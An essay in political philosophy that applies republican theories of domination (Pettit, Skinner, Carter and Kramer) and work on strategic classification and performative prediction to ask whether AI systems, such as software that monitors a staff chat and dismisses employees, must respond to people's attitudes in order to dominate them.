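# Must an AI system notice and react to people's attitudes in order to dominate them?

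## What is domination, and who can dominate?

In republican political philosophy, a person is dominated when another agent has uncontrolled power to interfere in their choices, whether or not the agent ever uses that power. Philip Pettit (2026), in *Domination and Subordination*, distinguishes latitude from liberty using the example of an employer who could fire an employee for speaking out for or against the government. At election time, the employer lets the employee say what they like and keep their job. The employee has latitude but not liberty, because they speak with the employer's permission, which the employer could withdraw.

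"Republican" here refers to ancient Rome, not to any modern party. The Romans used the word *dominatio* for a master's hold over a slave. They contrasted the slave with the *liber*, the free person, who could make a standard range of choices under the protection of the law without asking anyone's permission. Pettit and the historian Quentin Skinner revived this way of thinking in the late twentieth century, and writers on artificial intelligence have recently taken it up.

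### The definition

The best-known definition of domination is on page 52 of Pettit's 1997 book *Republicanism*, and Dorothea Gädeke's *Does a Mugger Dominate?* (2020) starts from it. One agent has dominating power over another to the extent that (1) it has the capacity to interfere with them, (2) it can do so "on an arbitrary basis", and (3) the interference would affect "certain choices that the other is in a position to make". The words "to the extent that" make domination a matter of degree.

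An agent interferes with someone by removing one of their options, replacing it with a worse one, misrepresenting it, or credibly threatening to do any of these. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Domination* (2018) illustrates the first three with a bicycle. Wrecking the bicycle removes the option of riding it, slashing a tyre replaces that option with riding after a repair, and telling a gullible owner that only idiots cycle misrepresents the option. Dismissing an employee for speaking out likewise replaces the option of speaking and keeping the job with that of speaking and losing it. Misrepresentation requires only words and a listener who believes them, so it is the easiest kind of interference for a system that produces text.

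Some philosophers find Pettit's list too broad and count only the removal of an option as interference, while others find it too narrow because they think an agent can interfere without knowing it. The list also leaves out rewards, which ordinary talk about power would include. In an earlier essay, *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society* (2024), Pettit argues that a reward a person can refuse adds an option and leaves their existing ones alone. An employer who gives bonuses to flatterers therefore does not interfere with anybody. This makes flattering someone to win a favour weak evidence of domination, much weaker than flattering them to avoid being sacked.

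Pettit calls power "arbitrary" when the people subject to it cannot check or direct it. The word misleadingly suggests caprice or injustice, and in later work he prefers "uncontrolled". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Republicanism* retells an example of Pettit's in which Andrea gives Bob the keys to her alcohol cupboard and orders him not to return them on less than twenty-four hours' notice, however hard she begs. When Bob refuses her a drink, he obstructs her but does not dominate her, because he is following her own instructions. Republicans disagree about how much control is enough. Frank Lovett, the other main theorist of domination in this tradition, thinks effective rules known to everyone concerned are enough, even if the people under them had no say in writing them. Pettit wants those people to have control themselves, directly or indirectly. A company that publishes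 its disciplinary code and sticks to it may therefore meet Lovett's standard but not Pettit's.

The third part of the definition excludes trivial cases, or at least keeps them from mattering much. For example, someone who can always take the last seat in a café before you has a sort of power over your choices. For Pettit, a person, rather than just a choice, is dominated when such power threatens their basic liberties, the choices people need in order to get on in their society. His examples include speaking and associating with others, moving house, managing one's own affairs and entering contracts. Everyone must be able to exercise these choices at once, which rules out a liberty to drive on whichever side of the road one likes. The list changes with technology and culture. A Roman's basic liberties would not serve a citizen today, and it is debatable whether, say, access to an online account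 now belongs among them.

### Power that stays unused

The oldest example in this literature is the slave with a kindly master. The master has a legal right to whip his slaves whenever he pleases, but he mostly leaves them alone. On the view Isaiah Berlin made famous, freedom is non-interference, so people are free to the extent that others do not obstruct them. The kindly master's slaves then have a good deal of freedom, and more than a cruel master's slaves. Republicans find this absurd because the kindly master's slaves, though better off, still have a master.

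Suppose a slave studies his master's moods, learns how to stay on his good side, and suffers less and less interference over the years. If freedom is non-interference, his skill at pleasing his master makes him freer. Republicans reply that the skill has improved his life but not made him freer, since only a change in law, institutions or custom that cut the master's power would do that. Frederick Douglass, who had escaped from slavery, wrote that "it was slavery—not its mere incidents—that I hated".

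Pettit makes the same point using doors. For Berlin, a person is free only if every door in front of them is open. Pettit adds that there must be no doorkeeper who could shut a door at will, because a person who walks through a guarded door does so only with the doorkeeper's permission.

Some critics deny that unused power is itself the problem. Jeremy Waldron, one of several critics whom Gädeke discusses, holds that the prospect of interference is what matters, and that talking about capacities is an indirect way of estimating its likelihood. Others object that if bare capacity is enough, domination is everywhere, because any strong person could hurt a weaker one and any crowd could gang up on a passer-by. Pettit answers this second objection by distinguishing what an existing agent can do from what might possibly happen. Your employer, for example, can fire you now. Strangers might some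 day organise to persecute you, but until they do, no agent has that power, so there is only a risk of domination.

This distinction handles the case of the strangers well. It answers Waldron less well, since he could accept it and still ask why a power that will certainly never be used should trouble anybody. Republicans fall back on the example of the kindly master, which may be more persuasive than it should be because so much else is wrong with slavery. Pettit himself quotes Jake Zuehl's remark that the wrongness of slavery and caste is "heavily overdetermined". The employer who can fire at will is a cleaner test, and intuitions about that case are less unanimous.

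The law cannot make assault impossible, so no one can have complete protection. Pettit's rule of thumb for how much protection people need to count as free is the eyeball test. They have enough when they can look others in the eye without good reason for the fear or deference that a power of interference would warrant. Because the test concerns reasons rather than feelings, a timid person with nothing to fear passes it even while trembling, and a slave fails it even if he stares back defiantly. Deferring to a rich acquaintance in hope of patronage or affection does not count as failing, because the reason for deference does not come from a power to interfere. Pettit describes the standard for passing as a relation between equals, which makes the test awkward to apply when the powerful party is a company or a machine. Lovett and Pettit (2019), in *Preserving Republican Freedom*, reserve literal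 eye contact for dealings between persons and ask, more generally, whether someone can relate to the powerful party without reason for fear or deference.

### Why only agents dominate

A driver is equally stuck whether a flood or an official closes the road. Thomas Hobbes thought that both took away the driver's freedom. Berlin counted only the official, more or less by stipulation. Republicans agree with Berlin and give a reason. They hold that a choice is unfree because somebody else controls it, and a flood doesn't control anything in that sense because it has no will that could turn for or against the driver. Domination is also a complaint, and a complaint has to be against someone. Misfortunes such as bad weather and disease can deprive people of the capacity to choose, or leave them at the mercy of others who then dominate them, but the misfortunes do not dominate anyone. Some theorists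 reject this restriction and hold that markets, social norms or warehouse scheduling software can dominate with no agent behind them.

If dominators must be agents, much depends on what counts as an agent, and Pettit's definition is undemanding. In the 2026 paper, an agent is a system that can realise a goal reliably, though not infallibly, across variations in its surroundings, guided by its representations of them. *Five elements of group agency* (Pettit 2023) gives the example of a simple robot that stands bottles upright on a table. It scans the table, registers a bottle lying on its side, and adjusts its reach and grip to the bottle's size, shape and distance. It sometimes knocks a bottle to the floor, but it is still an agent. A sunflower that turns to follow the sun is not, because it copes with only one narrow kind of variation. The definition does not mention consciousness or emotion.

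The 2026 paper then divides agents by how they plan. A plan-making agent works out a suitable plan for each situation it meets, as a local council does when it looks for ways to reduce danger on the roads and beaches. A plan-taking agent has a stock of ready plans and applies whichever one fits, as the council's lifeguards do when a swimmer has cramp or a current is carrying someone out. Pettit allows that either kind can dominate. The lifeguards would dominate bathers if they had unlimited power to decide who was fit to swim. In earlier work with Lovett, however, he held that only agents that can handle an open range of circumstances have a will of their own, and he sets that restriction aside only for this discussion. The plan-takers he describes are also teams of people who each understand the plan. His definition of agency permits the further claim that a machine that merely follows stored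 plans could dominate someone, but his examples don't illustrate it.

People can be dominated without knowing it, but Pettit requires that the dominator be aware of having the power. Gädeke gives the example of a man in a park who doesn't know that there is a gun in his bag. On Pettit's account, he doesn't dominate the other visitors. The awareness condition is modest, since an employer can know that she can fire an employee without knowing what the employee thinks.

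The agency requirement has already led to disagreement about AI. Matthew Hamilton (2025) argues in *Digital Domination* that advertising and social media algorithms subject their users to unaccountable power. He also reports the contrary view of Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram, who say that algorithms have no wills and so cannot be dominating agents, and that government by algorithm might therefore reduce domination. By Pettit's standard, whether an algorithm can be a dominating agent depends on the algorithm. A fixed formula for scoring loan applications is closer to the sunflower, while a system that pursues a goal through changing circumstances is closer to the robot, and may well be more of an agent than the robot is. Sparks and Jayaram also concede that an algorithm may simply transmit the will of its makers.

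### Language models and AI agents

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to continue whatever text it receives, one word or fragment of a word at a time. On its own, it can answer questions but cannot look anything up or act on the world. Developers get around this with tool calling. As *Memorix* (2026) describes it, the model writes a request, for instance to run a search or send a message, other software carries it out, and the model continues from the result. Developers also add memory, meaning records that last from one session to the next. Conversational systems use it to store facts about their users, according to *When Agents Remember Too Much* (2026). With these additions, a model becomes what engineers call an agent. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) describes an agent as a system that repeatedly perceives its environment, reasons,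 acts and observes the consequences until it reaches its goal or exhausts its budget.

Engineers use "agent" in a sense close to Pettit's. Like the bottle robot, an AI agent with tools pursues a goal as circumstances change and adjusts to what it finds, but it does so over a far wider range of circumstances. Tools also give it more ways to interfere. A model confined to conversation can misrepresent a person's options, while one with authority over accounts, schedules or applications can also remove or replace them.

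### The claim in two forms

The three-part definition does not include watching people or responding to them. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, a 2026 paper on superintelligent AI, applies Pettit's test without adding such a condition. It argues that an agent far more capable than its overseers has an uncontrolled capacity to interfere, whether or not it uses that capacity, and that a formal right to override the agent is worth little if people lack the practical means. But the masters and employers in the standard examples can also find out what a particular person has said or done and treat that person accordingly, taking into account how the person will respond. This ability is called strategic responsiveness, and the question is whether domination depends on it.

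The strong claim is that an AI system without strategic responsiveness cannot dominate anyone, however much damage it could do. Lovett seems to have required something similar in his early work, where dominator and dominated must stand in a strategic relationship, meaning that what one of them is likely to do depends partly on what the other does. The strong claim goes further by requiring that the powerful party itself be able to notice and respond. The kindly master who leaves his slaves alone does not refute it, because he could start paying attention to them tomorrow, and the claim concerns a system that could not.

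In the weak form of the claim, such a system may dominate people, but without the usual effects. These are chiefly self-censorship and ingratiation, which arise because people anticipate how a powerful party might react.

Suppose that an AI agent takes over the employer's power to dismiss staff, is not accountable to them, and has no way of learning what they say. On the strong claim, it does not dominate the employee who wants to talk about the election. On the weak claim, it may, because it can still dismiss them at any time, though they have no reason to keep quiet around it or praise it. The eyeball test gives a mixed result here, since it is pointless to defer to a system that cannot register deference, but a person can have good reason to fear a system that has no information about them.

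## How does power change people's behaviour before it is used?

People often change their behaviour because of how a powerful party might react, before that party has done anything. An employee whose boss could sack them for speaking out may keep quiet at election time even though the boss has never mentioned politics. Keeping quiet out of such fear is self-censorship, and praising the boss so that he will leave you alone is ingratiation. Both are forms of anticipation, which is hard to see when it works because a boss whom everyone humours has no reason to sack anyone.

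### Courtiers and senators

In *The Discourse of Voluntary Servitude*, written in the early 1550s, Étienne de la Boétie asked why whole nations put up with a single tyrant. He thought the guards at the palace gate were mostly for show. The tyrant's real support came from five or six people who had his ear and profited from it, six hundred who profited under them, six thousand under those, and so on until millions had some small stake in the regime.

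The people nearest the tyrant gained the most from him, but de la Boétie considered them less free than the peasants they trampled on. A ploughman only has to carry out his orders, whereas a courtier has to guess what the tyrant wants before any order comes. He must therefore attend "to his words, to his intonation, to his gestures, and to his glance", and he gives up his own tastes for the tyrant's.

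The courtiers brought much of this on themselves, since they came to court to get rich. On Pettit's account, offering a man a province to govern doesn't interfere with him if he could refuse it, even if he fawns to get it. But ambition explains only how the courtiers got there. Once they have property and position, the tyrant can take both away, and de la Boétie lists favourites whose devotion didn't save them. Nero killed Poppaea, whom he adored, and Agrippina, the mother who had made him emperor. The essay recalls the fable of the fox who tells a lion feigning illness that it would gladly visit, but sees many tracks going into the den and none coming out.

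Skinner's lecture *A Third Concept of Liberty* (2002) draws on the Roman historians Sallust and Tacitus, whose histories show two ways that living at the mercy of a ruler restricts people. First, there are things they dare not say or do, including doing anything too well. Sallust remarks that absolute princes are more suspicious of good subjects than of bad ones, because another man's virtue makes a prince look smaller. Able people therefore learn to hide their abilities. Second, people dare not withhold agreement when the ruler asks for their advice.

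Under the emperor Tiberius, leading senators competed to propose the most abject motions. As Tacitus tells it, no one had threatened them, and they did it because they knew they depended on the emperor. Tiberius despised the performance and used to say on leaving the senate house that these men were ready for slavery. But he could not bear public freedom either, so it is hard to say what would have pleased him. People act on what they believe the powerful want, and when a ruler gives no orders, they have to guess at much of it.

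Not everyone joined in. The high priest Piso never proposed anything servile of his own accord, spoke with moderation when he had to speak, and died a natural death, which Tacitus thought rare for a man of his rank. Arruntius foresaw a worse servitude coming and killed himself.

The historians worried most that, over time, people who hid their talents would lose them and people who flattered the powerful would come to flatter without needing a reason. When the emperor Otho announced that he was going to war, the crowd cheered him "neither for feare nor for love, but onely upon a delight in servility", in a 1591 translation. Sir Thomas Hedley raised the same worry in the House of Commons in 1610. He argued that if the king could take subjects' lands and goods at will, they would stop putting effort into things they could not be sure of keeping.

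One objection is that the senators did this to themselves. Berlin held that people lose liberty only when somebody gets in their way, and nobody had stopped the senators from speaking plainly. Skinner answers by comparing them with people who give in to threats. A merchant who hands a robber his purse also looks over his options and picks the least bad one. If the robber's threat makes the merchant unfree, then the senators' choice to flatter can't show that they were free. This is a good answer to Berlin, who agreed that coercion takes away freedom, but it doesn't work against Hobbes, who thought that a person could act from fear and still act freely.

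In the lecture, Skinner says that dependence restricts liberty only when people are aware of it. On this view, an employee who happily voices her opinions because she doesn't know her boss could fire her for them has not yet lost any liberty. Pettit thinks she is already dominated. In *Freedom, Silent Power and the Role of an Historian*, Biały and Skinner discuss a version of the theory closer to Pettit's, in which having a master is enough to make someone unfree. Skinner's examples there include workers without a union whose employers can dismiss them at will, and poor countries that give a foreign investor low taxes and loose regulation without being asked.

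### The rule of anticipated reactions

Power that works through anticipation is hard to study because it leaves few traces. In 1937 the political scientist Carl Friedrich illustrated this with a remark by Sir Eyre Crowe, a senior official at the British Foreign Office. When asked how much public opinion influenced British foreign policy, Crowe could think of only one instance, a dispute over Venezuela in which the public had forced the Foreign Office to change course. Friedrich thought Crowe had missed nearly all of the influence. Officials considered almost every day how the public or Parliament would react to a move, and they rarely had to change course because they usually guessed right.

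Friedrich called this the rule of anticipated reactions. If a group has forced others to reverse even one decision, it has probably influenced many other decisions that nobody reversed. Counting how often a powerful party steps in will therefore badly understate its power. The count may also rank two powerful parties in the wrong order, because the one that people fear more may have to step in less often.

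In Friedrich's example, however, government officials are the ones guessing, and they worry about how voters will react. Republicans want governments to behave like this. A minister who drops a bad plan because Parliament would reject it is under control. She risks losing an office that she holds on the public's behalf, whereas the courtier risks losing his property and his life to someone he has no means of checking. Both try to predict someone else's reaction, so anticipation cannot be all that is wrong with the courtier's position.

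Friedrich's rule posed a problem for the definition of power that Robert Dahl, another political scientist, had proposed in the 1950s. Dahl looked for cases in which one person's action gets another to do what they would not otherwise have done. Jack Nagel (1968), in *Some questions about the concept of power*, objected that this leaves out influence through anticipated reactions. By Dahl's test, a boss whose staff never dare to annoy him has exercised no power over them. In a 1975 book, Nagel defined power as a causal relation between an actor's preferences about an outcome and the outcome. On this definition, the boss has power if the staff are silent because he prefers silence, even if he takes no action.

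Nagel used the theory of subjective expected utility to explain how a person's preference can have effects while that person does nothing. In this theory, people judge each option by adding up how good or bad its possible results would be for them, weighting each by how likely they think it is. Staff who expect their boss to punish them for talking back will therefore count the punishment as a reason not to do it before he has punished anyone.

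The definition fits a successful courtier, who gives the tyrant what he wants unasked. It fits the senators less well, since their motions disgusted the man they were trying to please. It also covers much more than domination. If a man cooks his wife's favourite dinner because he loves her, her preference causes the outcome, but neither has wronged the other. The sociologist Steven Lukes (2012) has a broader account of power. He denies that power requires any positive, intended action by the powerful, and his examples include people who defer to them, people who are attracted to them and people who censor themselves for fear of a reaction. A person who sincerely admires the boss is not anticipating a reaction, so admiration and self-censorship need different explanations.

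The philosopher Thomas Wartenberg gives the example of a worker who obeys after seeing others fired. The boss need not have threatened this worker or given him any special instruction. One dismissal changes the conduct of everyone who saw it, much as Friedrich's one reversal stood for many decisions that officials had quietly adjusted. Wolfgang Balzer's *A Theory of Power in Small Groups* (1992) turned Wartenberg's account into a formal model. In the model, a subordinate does something he did not originally intend, and power depends partly on people believing that one party's action causes the other's. That belief can be false. If the boss fired those workers for theft, a colleague who thinks they were fired for answering back will still keep quiet.

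The worker judges his own prospects by how people in the same position are treated, which may suggest that bosses hold this power over workers generally. Wartenberg held that domination is fundamentally a relation between groups, though the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a minority position. People who give way also add to the pressure on others. The same entry mentions Václav Havel's greengrocer in communist Czechoslovakia, who puts the regime's slogans in his shop window. This signals his own cooperation and extends the regime's reach, since each slogan makes a window without one easier to notice.

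### Flattering the doorkeeper

In 2011 Pettit used ingratiation to argue that freedom cannot be the absence of interference. He modelled the argument on one that Berlin had used against Hobbes, who thought that people are free if nothing stops them from doing what they want. Suppose there are two doors, A and B, and somebody has locked B. By Hobbes's standard, a person who wants to go through B is not free, but could become free just by coming to prefer A. Berlin thought this absurd, because a prisoner does not become free by learning to like prison. He concluded that a person is free only if both doors are open, including the one they do not want to go through.

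Pettit then supposes that an ill-disposed doorkeeper at door B means to shut it. If freedom requires only open doors, the person can become free by winning the doorkeeper over, for example by fawning on him. Pettit finds it just as absurd that anyone could free themselves by "toadying and fawning and placating". He therefore insists that there be no doorkeeper at all. He credits this conclusion to republicans like the eighteenth-century writer Richard Price, who held that a person who depends on someone else's goodwill is not free.

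A defender of Berlin can say that the two cases differ. The prisoner who learns to like his cell changes only his own attitude, and the door stays locked. The flatterer who succeeds gets the doorkeeper to let him through. If a prisoner talks a guard into releasing him, we would normally say that he has got free, whatever we think of his methods. Republicans will answer that he is out only by the guard's permission, which is a serious point if the guard can drag him back tomorrow. But this answer assumes that needing permission makes a person unfree, which is what the argument was supposed to prove.

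The argument is more convincing when the flattery can never stop. Pettit's favourite example is Nora in Ibsen's play *A Doll's House*. The law gives her husband Torvald, a banker, great power over her, but he dotes on her and lets her do nearly anything a banker's wife might be expected to want. John Danaher points out, in an essay for the IEET, a think tank on technology and ethics, that Nora has to keep ingratiating herself with Torvald and matching her preferences to his if she wants a life without trouble. She adapts her wants, like Berlin's prisoner, and also tries to win over her doorkeeper, Torvald. It would be odd to say that she becomes freer as she gets better at this, as it would be with the slave who learns his master's moods.

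Danaher's essay also discusses the claim of the political theorist Matthew Hoye and the criminologist Jeffrey Monaghan that mass state surveillance requires every citizen to ingratiate themselves. They think that a surveillance network works as though no particular agent were behind it, so citizens have no one in particular to win over. People can at most stay within what they take to be the limits, which seems closer to self-censorship than to ingratiation.

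### What the flatterer has lost

Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer, who defend the view that freedom is non-interference, think this view can explain the flatterer's loss. They had made this kind of reply to republicans by 2008, before Pettit's article on Berlin, but it also applies to his doorkeeper. They ask which combinations of actions are open, rather than whether each action is open on its own. A person who must flatter the doorkeeper can go through door B or refrain from flattering, but cannot do both, because the doorkeeper is disposed to interfere.

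The table applies this test to four situations and compares the results with Pettit's.

| Who is at door B? | Flatter and go through | Go through without flattering | Does Pettit count the person as dominated? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Open | Open | No |
| A hostile doorkeeper whom nothing will move | Closed | Closed | Yes |
| A hostile doorkeeper who gives way to flattery | Open | Closed | Yes |
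| A friendly doorkeeper who needs no flattery | Open | Open | Yes |

The third row shows how to answer the charge of absurdity. A person who flatters this doorkeeper to get through has not made themselves freer, because they are using an option they already had and still cannot get through without flattery.

The same reasoning applies to Hamilton's example of a spouse who heaps praise on a belligerent partner to avoid the partner's temper. Hamilton says the spouse has negative liberty, Berlin's freedom from interference, to the extent that nobody interferes. Carter and Kramer would disagree, since the spouse can't both withhold the praise and avoid the partner's temper.

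A doorkeeper who can be won over for good by flattery is a harder case for them, because flattering him moves a person from the third row to the fourth. By their count, that person really has become freer. I don't think this is a serious problem for their view. Someone who turns an enemy into a reliable friend has opened doors, and our distaste for how they did it may be more about their dignity than their freedom.

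The deeper disagreement is about the first and last rows, which look identical in the two middle columns. For Carter and Kramer, the only possible difference between having no doorkeeper and having a friendly one is the chance that he turns hostile. Pettit thinks the doorkeeper's power is itself a loss of freedom, however small that chance. In his 2002 lecture, Skinner is closer to Carter and Kramer's view than one would expect. He concedes in a footnote that people who knew their absolute ruler would never interfere would be under no constraint, though he adds that the slightest probability of interference puts some pressure on them.

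Carter and Kramer therefore give the better account of how self-censorship and ingratiation leave people worse off, because they can identify the option each person has lost. One can no longer speak frankly and keep the job, and another can no longer stay silent in the Senate and keep his standing. Pettit's account explains why these people would still have a complaint if their rulers became kinder, and why learning to flatter well is no remedy. But it counts all three people with a doorkeeper as dominated and does little to show how much worse off one is than another.

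### When silence pays

In the same footnote, Skinner suggests a formula in which the pressure on someone equals the probability of interference multiplied by the harm they expect from it. This measures the danger, but danger alone does not make people keep quiet. They censor themselves when they think silence will make them safer, so a calculation has to compare what happens to those who speak with what happens to those who don't.

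Suppose that an employee is deciding whether to say something that the boss may dislike. Let p be the chance that he notices how she behaves. If he notices frankness, he punishes it with chance rF, and if he notices silence, he punishes that with chance rS. Let L be what she would lose, and b what speaking is worth to her, measured in the same units. On average, speaking brings her b − p × rF × L, and silence brings her −p × rS × L. Silence is the better bet when

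p × (rF − rS) × L > b

In an invented example, suppose p = 0.2, rF = 0.5, rS = 0.1, L = 100 and b = 5. The left side is 0.2 × (0.5 − 0.1) × 100 = 8, which is more than 5, so silence is the better choice. If the boss notices half as often (p = 0.1), the left side is 4 and speaking is better. The two options are equally good at p = 0.125.

A courtier whom the tyrant watches all day has p = 1, which raises the left side to 40. He needs a far better reason to speak his mind than a ploughman the tyrant never sees, though both face the same tyrant and the same possible loss. For Wartenberg's worker, the estimate of rF changes. If he used to think the boss punished only a fifth of the frank remarks the boss noticed, the left side was 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2, and he spoke. After watching colleagues lose their jobs, he puts rF at 0.5 and falls silent, although the boss has done nothing to him.

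The same calculation applies to flattery, except that the employee now risks punishment for silence instead of frankness. If the boss punishes a tenth of the silences he notices and none of the compliments, flattering him saves her 0.2 × 0.1 × 100 = 2 on average, so she will do it if she minds it less than that. Silence was riskier under Tiberius, and more people thought flattery worth the humiliation.

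In the first example, the boss leaves the employee 7 worse off. Without him she would speak and gain 5, but with him she stays silent and still faces a risk that counts as a loss of 2. A calculation like Carter and Kramer's can include both losses. If the boss becomes so kind that he never punishes anyone, the total loss falls to zero, and only someone who agrees with Pettit will say that she has lost anything by having him as her boss.

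The calculation also leaves out some harms that Tacitus and Hedley cared about. It treats b as what speaking is worth to the speaker, but a ruler's other subjects also suffer when nobody will tell him that his plan is bad. Skinner notes that the parliamentarians worried about rulers who hear only flattery. The calculation also ignores habit. Otho's crowd had stopped weighing risks, and would probably have gone on cheering for some time under an emperor who punished no one.

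The employee gains nothing by keeping quiet if rF = rS. If both are 0.5 and p is still 0.2, the left side is zero. She should say what she likes, although her expected loss from punishment is now 10 whatever she does, five times what it was when she kept quiet under the first boss. An AI agent that dismisses staff and cannot learn what they say puts her in a similar position. If it gives each of them a 5 per cent chance of dismissal, she expects to lose 5 whether she speaks or not, so the risk gives her no reason to keep quiet.

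## What must the powerful party be able to notice and do?

An AI agent that dismisses staff at random gives them no reason to keep quiet, unlike a tyrant who studies his courtiers. Many systems fall between these extremes, because they can detect only some things about people and react to only some of what they detect. Suppose a company's software monitors the staff chat and can dismiss people, and an employee wants to write there that the new shift rota is unfair. What she should do depends on which of five kinds of software the company has installed.

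### Five systems for one chat

The simplest case is a lottery. Each month the software picks one in every hundred names on the payroll at random and dismisses those people, without reading the chat. Neither silence nor flattery protects an employee, so she would do better to save money or look for another job. This assumes she knows it is a lottery. If the company won't explain its choices, the staff will look for a pattern. If two of the first three people dismissed had complained about the rota, the others may stop mentioning it, even though the software never read the complaints.

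A word filter searches every message for words on a fixed list, such as "strike" and "union", and dismisses whoever wrote them. Employees now have a reason to watch what they write, but they only need to avoid the listed words. They can still discuss a strike by calling it a picnic, though this will confuse a few colleagues. Flattery doesn't help, because the filter dismisses someone who praises the managers and mentions a strike at the bowling alley just as it dismisses someone who calls for a strike. If the company keeps the list secret, staff who know that it exists have to guess what is on it and will probably avoid many words that aren't.

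The third system keeps a record on each person and dismisses anyone who complains, say, three times in a year. One complaint does an employee little harm by itself but brings her closer to dismissal. The company can also adopt a stricter rule next year and apply it to old messages, so she may have reason to hold back remarks that nobody would punish today. Flattery helps if it can offset complaints, for instance if thanking a manager cancels one. She has to keep hiding her attitudes for years, and if the rules also flag a sudden drop in messages, she can't safely stop writing all at once.

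An inference system estimates what each employee thinks of the company from messages that have nothing to do with it. It might use how quickly she answers, whether she jokes, and whom she writes to late in the evening. Using "picnic" as a code word for "strike" no longer helps her. She has to seem content in everything she writes, without knowing which habits give her away, and she can't control some of the evidence, such as how often disgruntled colleagues write to her. Flattery helps if the system treats it as a sign of contentment, but it has to fit the rest of her behaviour.

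Better inference can make silence less worthwhile. In the earlier calculation, silence was worth 8 to the employee and speaking was worth 5. If software catches more silent dissenters, raising the share of noticed silences that are punished from a tenth to four-tenths, silence is worth only 2, and she may as well complain. If software read attitudes perfectly and punished them instead of remarks, dissenters would have no reason to watch their words. They could protect themselves only by no longer minding the rota, just as Berlin's prisoner learns to like his cell.

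The last system also makes inferences, but it takes into account that the staff know about it. A frightened employee and a contented one might both write that the new rota is great, so the software gives such messages little weight. It may also count a spotless record against an employee. Flattery works only in forms that discontented people would be unwilling to use, such as volunteering for the worst shifts or informing on a colleague. A little criticism may work better than none, at least until everybody learns this and adds some. Contented staff suffer as well, because the software discounts their sincere praise.

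| System | Does keeping quiet pay? | Does flattery pay? | What does hiding cost? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lottery | No | No | Effort, for no benefit |
| Word filter | Yes, about the listed words | No | Little: another word will do |
| Record on each person | Yes, even about things the rules now allow | If praise offsets complaints | Years of consistency |
| Inference from harmless messages | Less as the inference improves | If it fits everything else she does | Constant acting |
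| Inference that discounts flattery | Sometimes, though silence may look suspicious | Only in expensive forms | The most, and contented staff pay too |

The word filter and the record detect what a person writes and treat her accordingly. Inference lets a system do the same with what she thinks. Of the five systems, only the one that discounts flattery also takes account of how she will respond, which full strategic responsiveness requires. But the word filter alone is enough to make people censor themselves.

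### Adapting to a published rule

Children from homes with many books tend to do well at school, so a school might choose its pupils by counting the books at home. Parents who found out could buy many books and never open them. *Strategic Classification* (Hardt, Megiddo and colleagues, 2015) uses this example to introduce a game between two players, Jury and Contestant. Jury publishes a rule that accepts some people and rejects others. Contestant, who knows the rule, may then change whatever it measures, at a cost.

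Let x be a person's present score and y a score they could move to. Let f(y) be 1 if the rule accepts a person with score y and 0 if it rejects them, v the value of acceptance, and c(x, y) the cost of moving from x to y. Each person chooses the y that maximises

v × f(y) − c(x, y)

The original paper counts acceptance as +1 and rejection as −1, so acceptance is always worth 2 more than rejection. People move only if moving costs them less than 2. Using v instead of 2 lets the gain from acceptance vary.

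Suppose now that the company gives each employee a chat score, which rises when they thank a manager and falls when they complain. It announces that anyone below 600 will go on the redundancy list. Staying off the list is worth 5 units to each employee, and every 10 extra points takes away 1 unit through tedium and lost self-respect. An employee on 560 loses 4 units by reaching 600 and comes out 1 ahead. An employee on 540 would lose 6 to gain 5, so she doesn't try. Everyone between 550 and 600 moves up to exactly 600 and stops there, because further points bring no benefit. The managers get more thanks from people who were mildly discontented the week before, but no more from the most loyal staff or the angriest.

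The staff are closer to meeting a known requirement than to ingratiating themselves with a patron, because a cut-off has no goodwill to win and they don't have to guess what will satisfy it. They would make the same calculation whether the rule were a line of code or a notice on the wall, and that calculation doesn't depend on the rule understanding anybody.

People do behave like this outside the model. In *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) ran an experiment with 1,557 people in Kenya, using a smartphone app that recorded how they used their phones, much as some lenders do to set credit limits. They first paid participants to change particular habits and measured how hard each habit was to change. Outgoing calls and texts were easier to change than incoming ones, which depend partly on other people, and simple habits were easier to change than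 complicated ones. In another part of the experiment, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to anyone whose phone use led it to classify them as, for example, a high earner.

When participants knew how the rule worked, ordinary machine-learning rules lost 23 per cent of their predictive performance on average. A rule that gave less weight to easily faked habits lost about 8 per cent. The participants were trying to win a prize, and on Pettit's account offering a prize does not interfere with anyone, so the experiment demonstrates adaptation but not domination. The paper also cites cases in which people had something to lose. For instance, after a census added a question about flat-screen televisions, people under-reported owning one by 16 per cent in a follow-up survey, in order to look poorer.

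Secrecy protects a rule only for a while because, as Hardt and colleagues point out, rules leak and outsiders can work them out by watching who gets accepted. They propose that Jury instead choose a rule that still works after everyone has adapted to it. If the company wants to spare only people whose unforced score is at least 600, it can set the cut-off just under 650. Reaching it would cost someone on 590 almost 6, so they give up, while someone on 600 can reach it for just under 5 and does. The company has discounted the flattery correctly, using only the value of a job and the cost of a compliment.

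Some people who deserved to pass now bear a cost to do so. *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification* (2018) measures this as social burden, the average cost that qualified people must bear to be accepted. If the qualified staff are spread evenly between 600 and 700, half of them already clear the new cut-off and the other half bear an average cost of 2.5, so the social burden is 1.25 per person. With the cut-off at 600 it was zero. The paper finds a general trade-off between an institution's accuracy and the burden on individuals.

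How well Jury can do depends on what people must give up to game its rule. When that is simple, like the money for more books, Hardt and colleagues give an efficient method for finding a nearly optimal rule. They tried it on review spam from Apontador, a Brazilian social network, where a spammer who removes a link to malware also loses the point of the message. Even with rough estimates of what spammers would give up and only a little gaming, it classified more accurately than a standard method. When what people must give up can follow any pattern, they proved that finding a nearly optimal rule is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows a method that is fast in every case. *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction* (2026) proves that, under a standard assumption about which problems are hard, no fast method can always find even a locally optimal rule, one that no small change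 would improve. These results concern the worst cases, and they don't prevent an employer from discounting easy praise reasonably well.

### Rules that follow the population

A company could also refit its rule to the latest data every month. If enough people write "picnic" when they mean "strike" and then walk out, the next version of the filter will include "picnic". The refit only picks up a new correlation across the whole staff, though the filter will seem to have understood the code.

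*Performative Prediction* (Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues, 2020) provides a general theory of rules that change the data their owners later use to refit them. A bank that expects a customer to default may charge a high interest rate, which makes default more likely. Strategic classification is a special case, in which the data change because people game the rule. The general theory doesn't specify why the data change. According to the survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning; Robustness, Fairness, Improvement & Causality* (2025), the main difference between the two approaches is that strategic classification starts from what each person wants, whereas performative prediction assumes only that people's data shift smoothly as the rule changes.

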